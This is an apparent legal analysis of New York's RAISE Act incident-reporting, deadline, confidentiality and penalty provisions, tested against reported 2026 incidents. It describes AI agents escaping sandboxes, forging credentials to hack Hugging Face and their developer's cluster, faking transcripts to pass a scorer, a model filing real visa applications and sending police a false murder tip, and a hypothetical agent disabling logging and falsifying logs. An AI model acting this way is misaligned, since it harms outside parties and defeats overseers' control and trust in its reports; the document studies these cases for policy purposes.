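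The state's reply is good, but the words "to subvert" appear to require a purpose, and the agents' messages and written reasoning were mostly about getting a passing score.

The agents were also wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version never checked how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had. Their mistake probably would not help OpenAI, because the clause covers a model's use of deceptive techniques whether or not the techniques work.

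A lawyer for the state might have a stronger argument using the events of 13 July, when agents used forged administrator credentials to get into the internal service that supplied them with software. A forged credential is a false claim about who is asking for access, made to defeat an access control, so it fits the words "subvert controls" much better than a doctored transcript does. The objection is that nearly all hacking involves giving a computer something that it wrongly accepts. If that counts as deception, almost any model that breaks into its developer's systems has deceived its developer, and the word "deceptive" adds very little to the clause.

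Arnold and Llerena say the exception for evaluations designed to elicit the behaviour in question arguably does not apply to a hacking test, and the agents' reasoning supports their view. Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assigned task, and one wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized." It would be odd to hold that OpenAI designed the test to elicit an attack that even the agents could tell was not part of it.

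That argument works well for the faked transcripts but less well for the forged credentials, because tricking a system into granting access is close to what a hacking test is meant to elicit. OpenAI could argue that its agents did what the test called for, but to the wrong system. The exception clearly would not cover the agents' behaviour in May, which took place during training, but OpenAI's account of those weeks describes unauthorised messages and internet access, with very little that resembles deception.

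Finally, the deception must occur in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's own statements would help the state prove this. The company called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that highly capable agents, without proper safeguards, can now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model, which would make it hard for the company to argue that it had learned nothing new about the risk.

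But the hacking is what alarmed people. If the agents had attacked Hugging Face in the same way but kept honest transcripts, the event would have been about as dangerous. The faked entries were few and small, and a lawyer for OpenAI could argue that they showed only that a model was willing to cheat in a test. This seems a bigger obstacle than the evaluation exception, which has had most of the press attention. OpenAI could also say that the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but that is only a partial defence because the Act also concerns models that developers use internally.

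The Act probably would not have required a report, though a cautious company would have sent one. The evidence of deception also took a lot of work to establish. METR's researchers first arrived on 29 July, nine days after OpenAI had connected its agents to the attack, and used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. OpenAI may have found the faked transcripts sooner on its own. Still, the amount of work involved is fairly good support for Arnold and Llerena's complaint that the clause is circular.

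### The events of 19 July

From 13 July, agents turned back to OpenAI's own network, and they got furthest on 19 July. In one evaluation run that day, agents left their sealed environment, took full control of its host machine and moved on to other machines. In a separate run, agents based on a different internal model used material left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator access. They took control of a research cluster and reached credentials for other OpenAI services. They also changed the network in a way that may have exposed some internal systems to internet traffic.

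At least some of this activity involved another model, from the same family as OpenAI's then forthcoming Astra, although people often attribute all of it to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says the activity played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. It did set off the alert that led OpenAI to discover its agents' role there.

OpenAI was the only victim. Its monitoring detected the activity the same day, far sooner than the company had linked its agents to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI described the events publicly in August. METR's investigation covered nothing after 13 July, so there is no independent account of how these agents reasoned or whether they faked any records.

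Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, so again only the deception clause could apply. The forged credentials support a stronger argument here than in the Hugging Face incident, because the agents used them to take over the developer's own infrastructure. It is also easier to argue that the risk increased. A developer's ability to shut a model down depends on the computers it runs on, so a model with administrator rights over those computers is closer to escaping control for good than one that has read another company's files. OpenAI could reply that its monitoring worked, that it began stopping the evaluations that day, and that the agents were trying to pass a test, not to avoid being switched off.

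OpenAI might never need to make that argument, because it has said that the model in the second run was for internal use only and not intended for release. This model too may therefore fall outside the Act. If so, the event that matters most for catastrophic risk may have the weakest connection to New York.

### Twenty visa applications and a murder tip

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a model under test a practice copy of a US government form to fill in. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) counts 20 incomplete visa applications, filed in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems had never been compromised. Anthropic disclosed the applications publicly in October and had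 itself reported them to the government.

The RAISE Act would not have required a report. The model had exceeded the limits of its task, which might count as a loss of control on a loose reading, but nobody was injured. If the applications misled anyone, they misled the State Department, and the deception clause covers only deception of the developer. A report might have been required if the model had hidden the mistake from Anthropic, for example by recording the live site as the practice copy so that nobody would intervene. Hoefer thinks the episode looks like a control incident under the federal government's guidance, which does not require harm to outsiders.

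The other Anthropic case involves much plainer deception. On 18 July a model sent false information to the Philadelphia police through a website for tips about unsolved murders, according to *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026). The model posed as a person who knew something about a real case, writing, "I may have information regarding this case" (ABC News, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, 2026). The tip does not seem to have diverted police resources (Bonifacic, *An Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police*, 2026).

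Anthropic discovered the tip in late September, nine or ten weeks after the model had sent it. The company told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police made the matter public two days later and criticised the delay. A 72-hour deadline would not have shortened the weeks before the discovery, because Anthropic couldn't report a tip it didn't know about.

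A model pretended to be a witness and lied to the police about a killing, but Anthropic would not have had to report the incident to New York because the model deceived detectives rather than its developer. Anthropic may well have lost control of the model, but nobody was hurt as a result.

That was partly luck. If detectives had believed the tip and injured a man while arresting him, the same behaviour might have become reportable as a loss of control resulting in bodily injury. Anthropic could have argued that a police decision caused the injury. Either way, its duty to report would have depended on what happened in Philadelphia after the model had finished, even though the model's behaviour would have been equally worrying with or without the injury.

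### California's answer

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, was in force when these incidents happened. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days (Mayer Brown, 2025). A state official has therefore already had to decide whether the Hugging Face incident meets a nearly identical definition.

At a hearing of a California assembly committee on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Mission Local added that the law had not covered the Anthropic incidents then known, a similar one at Meta, or the hijacking of a German website by OpenAI agents in May. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

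Snow's answer would not bind New York. It was an official's statement at a hearing, not a court's decision, and he gave it 16 days before METR published its findings on the faked transcripts. DIGIT could disagree based on the same facts, but it would be the first regulator to do so, and a developer deciding whether to report a similar event in 2027 would surely cite California's reading.

Soon after OpenAI's announcement, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still thought the law was strong but that there was more work to do. By September he was arguing that California should have enacted his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. He told Mission Local that the bill's critics had been wrong and that it would have covered the hack because it could be triggered in several ways.

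Wiener was running for Congress at the time and had an obvious interest in saying so. He is probably right about the coverage, since SB 1047 defined a safety incident much as New York's 2025 bill did, and neither required an injury. Alex Bores, the assemblyman behind New York's bill, also called the veto a mistake. Even OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

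### The lawsuit and the 80 incidents

On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco under older laws. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance, but not SB 53.

The state alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. It calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company assured the public that it strictly controlled these tests while ignoring or missing signs that agents had got out. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told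 it about the attack. But OpenAI's technical report says the company learned of it through an internal alert, and then exchanged evidence with Hugging Face.

The state's closest allegation to a failure to report is that OpenAI stonewalled state investigations, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). Obstructing an investigation is different from failing to file a report, which is required before any official asks a question. In principle, the unfair competition law allows the state to sue over breaches of other statutes, so a claim based on SB 53 need not appear on the complaint's first page. Such a claim would be awkward to bring, at least for the Hugging Face attack, because a state official had told legislators that no report was due.

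Press coverage of the suit often mentions 80 incidents. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) traced the number to the complaint, which alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing. The attorney general's press release gives the figure as "at least 80". The figure is the state's account of what the company told it, not an independent investigator's count. If "lost control" was OpenAI's own phrase, the company would have trouble telling New York that similar events were not a "loss of control".

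Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) also reported allegations that agents had broken into city, state and federal agencies, schools and small businesses, and that OpenAI had disclosed only 28 of the 80+ incidents. If so, the company had not told the public about at least 52 of them.

If the allegation is accurate, it is the best evidence so far of how much the definition leaves out. Even if all 80 were losses of control, any that injured nobody would have met the definition only by passing the deception test. California learned the number by investigating OpenAI after a break-in that was already public, and a state that relied on mandatory reports might never have learned it.

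### What the 2025 bill would have required

The 2025 bill would have treated both hacking episodes as safety incidents. The agents acted autonomously and not at a user's request, and OpenAI's technical controls failed badly. The bill also required evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, and agents hacking a company for days on their own are good evidence of that.

More importantly, the bill might have required a report before the attack. By 5 July, OpenAI's responders knew that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. The bill gave developers 72 hours to report, so a report would have been due by 8 July, three days before the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI might not have sent one, since its responders did not yet understand what the agents were doing, and it is very uncertain whether New York could have prevented the attack. But a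 report would have given somebody outside the company a reason to ask why the evaluations had restarted.

The Anthropic cases are less certain. In both, a model seems to have done something nobody requested, but an unprocessed visa application is only remotely connected to a mass-casualty event. The false tip is a somewhat stronger case, because a model that impersonates a witness might impersonate other people for worse reasons. A developer could reasonably have decided to report these cases or not. Many of the 80 alleged incidents might have qualified, which would have meant a lot of reports from one company, but not too many for a regulator to read.

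| Event in 2026 | Breach of weights, with death or injury | Loss of control, with death or injury | Harm from a catastrophic risk | Deception of the developer | The 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | No | No: control lost, but no known injury | No: far too little damage | Arguable, but probably not: agents faked transcripts and forged credentials, but most of the danger came from the hacking | Reportable, perhaps from 5 July |
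| Agents take over OpenAI's research computers, 19 July | No | No: control lost, but no known injury | No | Arguable, and stronger on the risk, but the model may have no connection to New York | Reportable, if the model had a connection to New York |
| Anthropic's model files 20 visa applications, May and August | No | No: nobody injured | No | No: any deception was of the State Department | Doubtful: little evidence of increased risk |
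| Anthropic's model sends police a false murder tip, 18 July | No | No: nobody injured | No | No: the model deceived the police | Doubtful, but a stronger case than the visa applications |

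## Filing the report and who may read it

Section 1422 sets out when a developer that believes it has had a critical safety incident must report it, and what the report must contain. The section, which the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) reproduces in full, also covers what DIGIT may do with the report afterwards. The report can be very short. The deadline is harder to determine, because the reporting period can start at two different moments.

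### Two starting points for the clock

A developer has 72 hours to file a report, counted from either "a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred" or learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. News summaries tend to give only one of these starting points. The trade site CIO Dive, for example, described the deadline as 72 hours from learning that an incident occurred.

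Suppose an automated alert starts the investigation at 9 a.m. on a Monday in the case of the laboratory whose coding agent switched off the tool that recorded its commands and then faked the log.

| Hour | Time | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Monday, 9 a.m. | The alert goes off |
| 30 | Tuesday, 3 p.m. | Engineers confirm that the agent wrote the false entries, and find reasoning in which it planned to hide the missing tool |
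| 60 | Wednesday, 9 p.m. | The company's lawyers and safety staff determine that the event is a critical safety incident |
| 102 | Friday, 3 p.m. | Report due, if the clock started with the facts |
| 132 | Saturday, 9 p.m. | Report due, if the clock started with the determination |

Section 1422 joins the two starting points with "or" and does not specify which one applies when they differ. A lawyer for the company could argue that "or" lets the company comply by meeting the later deadline. The lawyer could add that applying the Friday deadline would leave the words about a determination with almost no effect, because a company can hardly determine that an incident has occurred before it has enough facts to believe that one has.

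Friday is still the better reading of the deadline. If a determination could always restart the clock, the words about reasonable belief would matter only for companies that never made one. A company could also control its own deadline by choosing when to meet and decide. And on Friday evening nobody could tell whether a company that was still deliberating had broken the law, because a determination the following week would excuse it. Legislators who wrote about the need for timely reports are unlikely to have wanted that. The words about a determination still have some use, since the state can find the date of a formal decision in a company's records more easily than it can prove when the facts became sufficient for a reasonable belief.

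It probably doesn't matter whether anyone at the company held the belief, as long as the facts would have supported it. The section also leaves open whose knowledge counts. Courts usually attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work, so the reporting period may begin when an engineer finds the false entries on Tuesday, even if the legal department first hears about them on Thursday.

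This makes hour 30 hard to identify except in hindsight. A careful company would count from the alert and try to file by 9 a.m. on Thursday, which is early enough on any reading. If it missed that time, it would file by Friday afternoon even if its lawyers still disagreed. It could state in the report that it was filing as a precaution and had not yet concluded that the event qualified. It would also log who learned what and when, because it would struggle to defend a later starting point without that record.

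The facts must support every element of the definition. If thieves copy a model's weights in March and a patient dies as a result in September, the deadline runs from when the developer learns enough to connect the death with its model. It is less clear whether a developer must report an incident that happens in December 2026 and comes to light in January 2027, but filing would be safer. The deadline depends on when the developer learns the facts, which suggests that a report is due, though courts are generally reluctant to apply new duties to old events.

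### The 24-hour warning

The deadline is shorter, at 24 hours, if a developer learns that a critical safety incident has put people in imminent danger of being killed or seriously injured. The developer must then disclose the incident to an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency with jurisdiction. If the laboratory finds at hour 40 that its agent used the unrecorded period to tamper with the safety controls of a chemical plant in Ohio, it must warn an authority by hour 64, presumably one in Ohio rather than New York.

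The warning does not seem to replace the report to DIGIT, since the police need to protect people now and DIGIT needs a record of what happened. But the 72-hour duty is "subject to" the 24-hour paragraph, so a company might argue that one call to the police is enough. A company can avoid the problem by making both disclosures. The requirement that the authority be appropriate to the incident "and as required by law" is also awkward. A company could read this as requiring a warning only where some other law already does, but the paragraph would then add almost nothing.

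A more serious weakness is that the 24-hour duty applies only to critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds, all except deception, require that somebody has already been harmed. In those cases a report may help prevent further harm, but it comes too late for the first victim. If a developer learns that thieves have its weights and are about to attack a hospital, but nobody has been hurt yet, section 1422 does not require a warning. Most companies would surely call the police anyway, and other laws might require them to.

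### What goes into the report

DIGIT must set up a mechanism for reporting that includes four items:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a short and plain statement describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

The laboratory could cover all four in three sentences. It would report that on 1 March its coding agent disabled a monitoring tool and falsified the log to hide it; that the agent appeared to be trying to defeat the laboratory's monitoring, which has raised the laboratory's estimate of the risk that the model could escape its control; and that the agent was in internal use. The list does not include the model's name, the number of people affected, whether the danger is over or what the laboratory is doing about it, but DIGIT may well ask for these on its form.

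Under the second item, a developer reporting a case of deception has to explain why the event demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, which is close to admitting in writing that its model is more dangerous than it had thought.

DIGIT can compare the date of the incident with the date of filing to see how long the developer took to notice the problem. A delay like the nine or ten weeks Anthropic took to discover its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police would be obvious from the report's first line.

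A developer that learns more after filing "may" amend its report, but the section doesn't require it to, even if the first version turns out to be badly wrong. The nearest thing to a duty of accuracy is in section 1421, set out in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026). That section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and isn't limited to public statements, so it should cover reports to DIGIT. But it excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. An honest mistake on the third day would therefore be lawful, and leaving it uncorrected probably wouldn't count as a new statement.

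Developers will know least about models that other people have modified. The section has no special rule for these models, but a developer can say in its short and plain statement what it doesn't know.

### What developers don't have to do

Section 1422 sets no deadline for detecting an incident, so a developer that monitors its models well will learn of more incidents, have more to report, and take on more legal risk than one that monitors them badly. The Act partly corrects this for large developers. Their published frameworks must describe in detail how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and section 1421 requires them to comply with those frameworks. A large developer that promises to review its agents' logs daily and does so only monthly has broken the law, even if it meets every reporting deadline. But each company writes its own promises, so vague ones are safer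 for it, and smaller frontier developers don't have to make any.

The RAISE Act also does not require a developer to find out why the incident happened, fix the cause or send a follow-up. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires much more, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025). Companies that sign the code report the chain of events, the root cause and the corrective action. They update the authorities every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of its resolution. They also look for incidents in outside sources such as news reports and research papers.

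Root-cause analysis can take months, so it is sensible to leave it out of a 72-hour report, but harder to defend leaving it out altogether. In early July, OpenAI's staff could have truthfully reported that agents had taken over an internal service, but the report would have been of limited use without the later finding that the agents were trying to fool a scorer. Regulators need that kind of explanation to tell whether other developers have the same problem.

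DIGIT could fill the gap by requiring a second report after 60 days, with the cause and the remedy. Section 1429, in the New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026), lets it consider additional reporting or publication requirements, specifically including information after a critical safety incident, so such a rule would seem to fall well within its power. DIGIT may also adopt rules that let developers comply by following an equivalent federal standard.

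DIGIT does not appear to have proposed any rules on incident reporting yet. If it proposed them today, New York's ordinary public comment period would run past 1 January, so developers will probably file their first reports under the statute alone. DFS's online guidance for frontier developers covers registration and mentions that the public will be able to report incidents. It is unclear whether the incident form will be in the registration portal.

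On 3 December, DFS opened an inquiry into how banks, financial technology companies and AI developers deploy and supervise AI agents that carry out tasks for consumers (Faridi, 2026, *NYDFS Requests Information On Agentic AI Oversight In Banks*). The inquiry is not a consultation on the RAISE Act, although the answers may influence how DIGIT thinks about loss of control. Davis Wright Tremaine suggests that DFS may seek a leading role in AI like the one it has had for almost a decade in cybersecurity, where it already enforces a 72-hour reporting rule.

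### Quarterly summaries of internal risk

Large frontier developers must also send DIGIT a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer requests and DIGIT accepts. The first should arrive by about the end of March 2027.

The summaries of internal risk assessments may be more useful than the incident reports, because they don't depend on anything having gone wrong. Laboratories often run more advanced models internally than the ones they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards, as Narayan (2026) points out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, published by the legal affairs site Lawfare. A summary could also tell DIGIT about near misses that meet none of the four definitions. If OpenAI had assessed its internal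 risks after its agents took over a research cluster on 19 July, an honest summary would almost certainly have mentioned the episode.

However, this duty only requires developers to summarise the assessments they carry out. A large developer's framework must describe how it assesses risk from internal use, but the Act doesn't specify how often it must do so. A company that assessed the risk once a year might have nothing to send in three of the four quarters. The Act also doesn't specify how long or detailed a summary must be. "We assessed the risk of our internal models evading oversight and consider it low" might qualify, though DIGIT could use its rulemaking power to require more. The ban on misleading statements should at least stop a company from calling a risk low when its staff had concluded otherwise.

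### Reports from the public

The reporting mechanism must be open to members of the public as well as developers. DFS's guidance, which Bot Mutiny quotes, confirms that once the Act is in effect "members of the public can report critical safety incidents". This could matter a great deal when someone else learns of an incident before the developer does. A warehouse manager, for example, would see an agent ignore a stop command before the developer did. Philadelphia's detectives could have filed a report about the false tip, although the tip wouldn't have met the definition of a critical safety incident.

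The four items suit developers better than the public. A warehouse manager can describe a broken arm but may not know which company's model was controlling the robot, let alone how much computing went into training it. DIGIT should therefore accept reports that give no legal reasons. It must review every report from a developer but only "may" review those from the public. This is reasonable for a small office that could receive thousands of minor complaints about chatbots, but the office could overlook the few reports that matter.

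Among members of the public who might report incidents, employees are probably the most valuable. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop (*New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*, 2026) that much of what regulators and the public know comes from companies' voluntary disclosures or from employees who raise concerns, sometimes sacrificing their careers. Section 1422 gives employees a way to report incidents but does not protect them from retaliation. They would have to rely on New York's general whistleblower law or on protections elsewhere.

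A report from the public could also start the developer's own period for reporting. If DIGIT receives a credible account from the warehouse and asks the developer about it, the developer has learned the facts and would find it hard to claim ignorance a week later. DIGIT doesn't have to ask, but doing so would be an easy way to improve a system that otherwise depends on companies noticing their own failures.

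### Where DIGIT can send a report

DIGIT must review each report from a developer, but the section sets no deadline for the review, requires no reply, and gives DIGIT no express power to order a change in how the developer works. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposed going further by involving a government agency in amending a developer's security and safety procedures after an incident.

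DIGIT may pass the report to "other governmental entities". When deciding whether to share it, the office considers factors such as the incident's severity, any continuing risk and the need to coordinate. It may also consider risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. California's parallel law gives officials less freedom. It lists the permitted recipients and requires officials to "strongly consider" those risks, according to the legal database Counsel Stack.

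The act treats the attorney general differently from other recipients. DIGIT "shall consider" sending reports to the attorney general, as appropriate, but doesn't have to send them. The obvious place to send them is the attorney general's new AI unit. EconoTimes reports that the unit is still hiring and that its incoming leader is Cristy Phillips, formerly a special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division. A developer that files a report should assume that the attorney general's office, which can sue it, will read the report, including the developer's explanation of why the event was serious.

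The list of recipients does not include private companies. If DIGIT had received a report about OpenAI's agents on 8 July 2026, it would have had no clear authority to forward it to Hugging Face or to other laboratories running similar tests, though it could perhaps have issued a general warning. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, argues that managing these risks depends on getting timely, actionable information to the right actors. When an AI agent is breaking into someone else's servers, the owner of those servers is often the one who needs the information.

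Other states count as governmental entities, and Narayan's article builds on this by proposing that states share confidential frontier AI safety reports through a secure platform that already exists for financial regulation. The idea suits New York unusually well, since DFS is a financial regulator and section 1422 already lets its office share reports beyond the state. Most states have no frontier AI law and would not otherwise receive these reports. Even California could benefit, because it gives developers 15 days to report and might receive a copy of New York's 72-hour report up to 12 days sooner.

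Reports are harder to keep confidential once they leave New York, because the state's exemption from its own public records law doesn't apply elsewhere. If DIGIT sent a report to an Ohio agency, a local journalist could request it under Ohio law, and the result would depend on that state's exceptions. DIGIT would need confidentiality agreements first, and in some states an agreement might not be enough. Every extra reader also makes a leak more likely. Sharing every report with every state therefore seems unwise, at least at first. Many states should quickly receive a report that stolen model weights are being used against hospitals, but most would have no way to act on a report of faked logs inside one laboratory.

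New York could also receive information from European regulators. OpenAI told the European Commission's AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, and LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act lets European regulators share what they receive. It is uncertain whether a state government office could qualify as a recipient.

### The public records exemption

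New York's Freedom of Information Law (article six of the Public Officers Law) lets anyone request records from state agencies. Section 1422 exempts reports of critical safety incidents from that law, even if DIGIT passes them to another New York agency. The exemption appears to cover reports from the public too, because they are also "submitted to the office pursuant to this section". California also runs a portal where developers and the public can file confidentially, according to the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the state's emergency services office (Cal OES), which links to the portal.

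The exemption does not stop the developer, or a member of the public who filed a report, from publishing the facts in the report. It also doesn't make the report privileged in court, so the attorney general could probably use it as evidence, and someone injured by a model might try to obtain it in a lawsuit under another law.

The exemption for the quarterly summaries is untidily drafted. Subdivision 6 exempts reports on assessments of internal-use risk "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but the duty to send the summaries to DIGIT comes from section 1422. Someone requesting the summaries could argue that there are no such reports under section 1421, so the exemption covers nothing and the summaries are open to the public.

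This argument would probably fail. The words "pursuant to" can just as easily describe the assessments, which a large developer carries out under the framework that section 1421 requires. On that reading, the summaries are reports of those assessments and the exemption covers them. Section 1422 also requires DIGIT to provide a confidential way of submitting the summaries and to restrict access to authorised staff, which would make no sense if any journalist could obtain a copy. Still, New York's courts read exemptions from the Freedom of Information Law narrowly, and a developer might assess internal risk outside its framework. The reference to section 1421 would then not clearly apply. Legislators could remove the doubt by adding a reference to section 1422.

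### An annual report about very few incidents

From 1 January 2028, DIGIT must produce a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed, along with any changes to the Act it recommends. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It goes to the governor, the leaders of both parties in each chamber, and the chairs and ranking members of two legislative committees. The section does not require DIGIT to publish the report, but a newspaper could request a copy because the exemption for incident reports doesn't cover it.

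Anonymising the information will be difficult, because there are few frontier developers and the definition is narrow. Suppose DIGIT reviews two incidents in 2027, one of which the developer has already described on its website. Any reader could subtract that incident from the totals and be left with the details of a single event at one of perhaps half a dozen companies. DIGIT could protect the company by including almost no detail, but then the legislature would learn little more than the number of incidents. Medical regulators can publish useful averages because they receive thousands of reports.

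### Secrecy and its costs

The exemption that keeps reports confidential probably encourages less frankness than its supporters hope, because it protects companies from embarrassment more than from liability. The usual argument for confidentiality is that companies write more frankly when their competitors and the press can't read the result. This is plausible, and frankness matters here because the Act requires so little in a report. A developer will be more willing to add details about its own mistakes if they won't be in the news. But the reader that a company's lawyers fear most is the attorney general, who may see the report anyway, and section 1422 offers no safe harbour in return for candour.

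Security is a better argument for limiting who may read a report. A report may describe how an agent escaped a sealed test environment, and for the first few weeks that description could help someone else's agent or a human hacker do the same. Trade secrets also deserve some protection, since an account of a training failure might reveal how the developer trains its models.

Both reasons weaken with time or have a simpler remedy. Once a company has fixed the vulnerability, a description of it is mainly useful to defenders. Trade secrets can be redacted. Section 1421 of the Act already lets developers redact sensitive passages from the frameworks and transparency reports they publish, if they describe the character of the redactions and keep the full text for five years. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident suggests that a company can publish a good deal about a serious failure without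 revealing its methods.

If incident reports stay secret permanently, other laboratories can't learn from the incidents, and customers can't consider them when choosing a model. Nobody outside government can check DIGIT's work either. If the office received an alarming report in February and did nothing, the public might first find out from a line in a table a year later, or after a second and worse incident.

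Keeping reports secret for a short period and then publishing a redacted version would keep most of the benefits. DIGIT may not need new legislation for this. Section 1422 exempts the reports from public records requests but doesn't forbid publication, and section 1429 mentions "publication requirements". DIGIT could require developers to publish their own account of each incident within, say, 90 days, with redactions on the same terms as section 1421. A developer might challenge the rule as an attempt to avoid the exemption. DIGIT's best answer would be that the exemption covers the report in DIGIT's files, while the rule requires the developer to write a separate public document.

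## Penalties for an incident that goes unreported

If a large frontier developer fails to report a critical safety incident, New York's attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. DIGIT can't impose this penalty itself. Section 1427 sets no minimum, and the amount depends on the severity of the violation (New York State Senate, *Violations*, 2026).

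She can sue a large developer on any of four grounds:

- it fails to publish or transmit a compliant document that the Act requires;
- it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its own framework;
- it fails to report an incident as section 1422 requires;
- it fails to comply with its own framework.

A single failure to report can fall under several of these. If the laboratory whose coding agent faked its logs had promised in its framework to report such events, and then hid this one, it would have broken both section 1422 and its own framework. If its next quarterly summary called the risk from internal use low, the attorney general might also allege a misleading statement and a non-compliant document. The penalties for four violations would total up to $10 million, with up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the others. A court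 might well treat all four as a single violation, but the Act doesn't address the question.

Section 1427 also doesn't require intent. The good-faith exception in section 1421 covers reasonable statements, not failures to report. If a developer doesn't report its agent's false entries because it honestly concludes that they don't show a materially increased risk, it has still broken the law if a court later disagrees. Its honesty should reduce the fine but wouldn't remove the liability. For a company's lawyers, this is probably the best reason to file in a doubtful case.

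### Counting violations

The Act doesn't define what counts as one violation. If a report is 60 days late and the whole delay is one violation, the developer can owe at most $1 million. If each day is a separate violation, the maximum is $1 million for the first day plus $3 million for each of the other 59, or $178 million.

The first reading is much stronger. Section 1427 refers to a developer that "fails to report an incident", which ties the violation to the incident rather than to the number of days it goes unreported. Section 1428 sets a daily penalty for failing to register, so the drafters presumably left one out of section 1427 on purpose.

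A late report almost certainly counts as a failure to report. The penalty applies to failing to report "as required by" section 1422, which includes the deadline, and nothing in the Act lets a developer cure the breach by filing afterwards. The attorney general is unlikely to sue over a report that is three hours late. But the maximum fine is the same whether a report is three days late or a year late, so section 1427 gives a company that has missed the deadline only one incentive to file at all, which is that the fine depends on severity. It would help if the attorney general announced that she will treat late reports leniently when the developer files them before anyone else discovers the incident.

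What counts as a "first" violation is also unclear. A developer might pay a fine in 2027 for publishing an incomplete framework and then hide an incident in 2028. Section 1427 refers to "a first violation" without adding "of the same duty", so the hidden incident would probably count as a later violation, with the $3 million cap.

The maximum penalty is harder to determine when the state discovers three unreported incidents together. The attorney general would count one first violation and two subsequent ones, for a maximum of $7 million. The developer could argue that the higher cap is meant to punish companies that didn't learn from an earlier fine, so a violation is "subsequent" only if it follows a judgment. All three would then be first violations, for a maximum of $3 million. The wording favours the attorney general, because "subsequent" means later, whether or not a court has ruled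 on the earlier violation, but a judge could still accept the developer's argument.

Under New York law, the state generally has three years to sue for a statutory penalty. If that period starts when a developer misses the reporting deadline, a developer that hides an incident in February 2027 may owe nothing under section 1427 by March 2030.

### A tenth of the original fines

The New York State Senate's text of the 2025 bill capped penalties at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. The table's figures hold if each concealed incident counts as one violation and the court imposes the maximum.

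| | RAISE Act | The 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|
| One concealed incident | $1 million | $10 million |
| As a share of $500 million in annual revenue | 0.2% | 2% |
| As a share of $20 billion in annual revenue | 0.005% | 0.05% |
| Three concealed incidents | $7 million | $70 million |
| As a share of $500 million in annual revenue | 1.4% | 14% |
| As a share of $20 billion in annual revenue | 0.035% | 0.35% |

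A $1 million fine equals about 26 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. The same share of an $80,000 household income would be $4.

Under a still earlier version of the bill, penalties could reach 5 to 15% of a developer's total compute costs, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*. A developer that had spent $1 billion on computing could have been fined $50 million to $150 million. A percentage-based fine grows with the industry, whereas a fixed cap matters less as revenues rise.

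In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews attributes the changes between the 2025 bill and the final text to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. The fines were probably lowered partly to match California, which also has a $1 million cap but doesn't raise it for later violations.

The amendment also removed the attorney general's power to seek an injunction, which may matter more than the money. Under the 2025 bill, she could have asked a court, for example, to order a company to hand over a missing report or stop an unsafe practice. Section 1427 mentions only civil penalties. She may still be able to seek court orders under section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law, which applies to businesses that break the law repeatedly or persistently, but that would be hard to use against a company that had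 hidden a single incident.

### The developers that section 1427 leaves out

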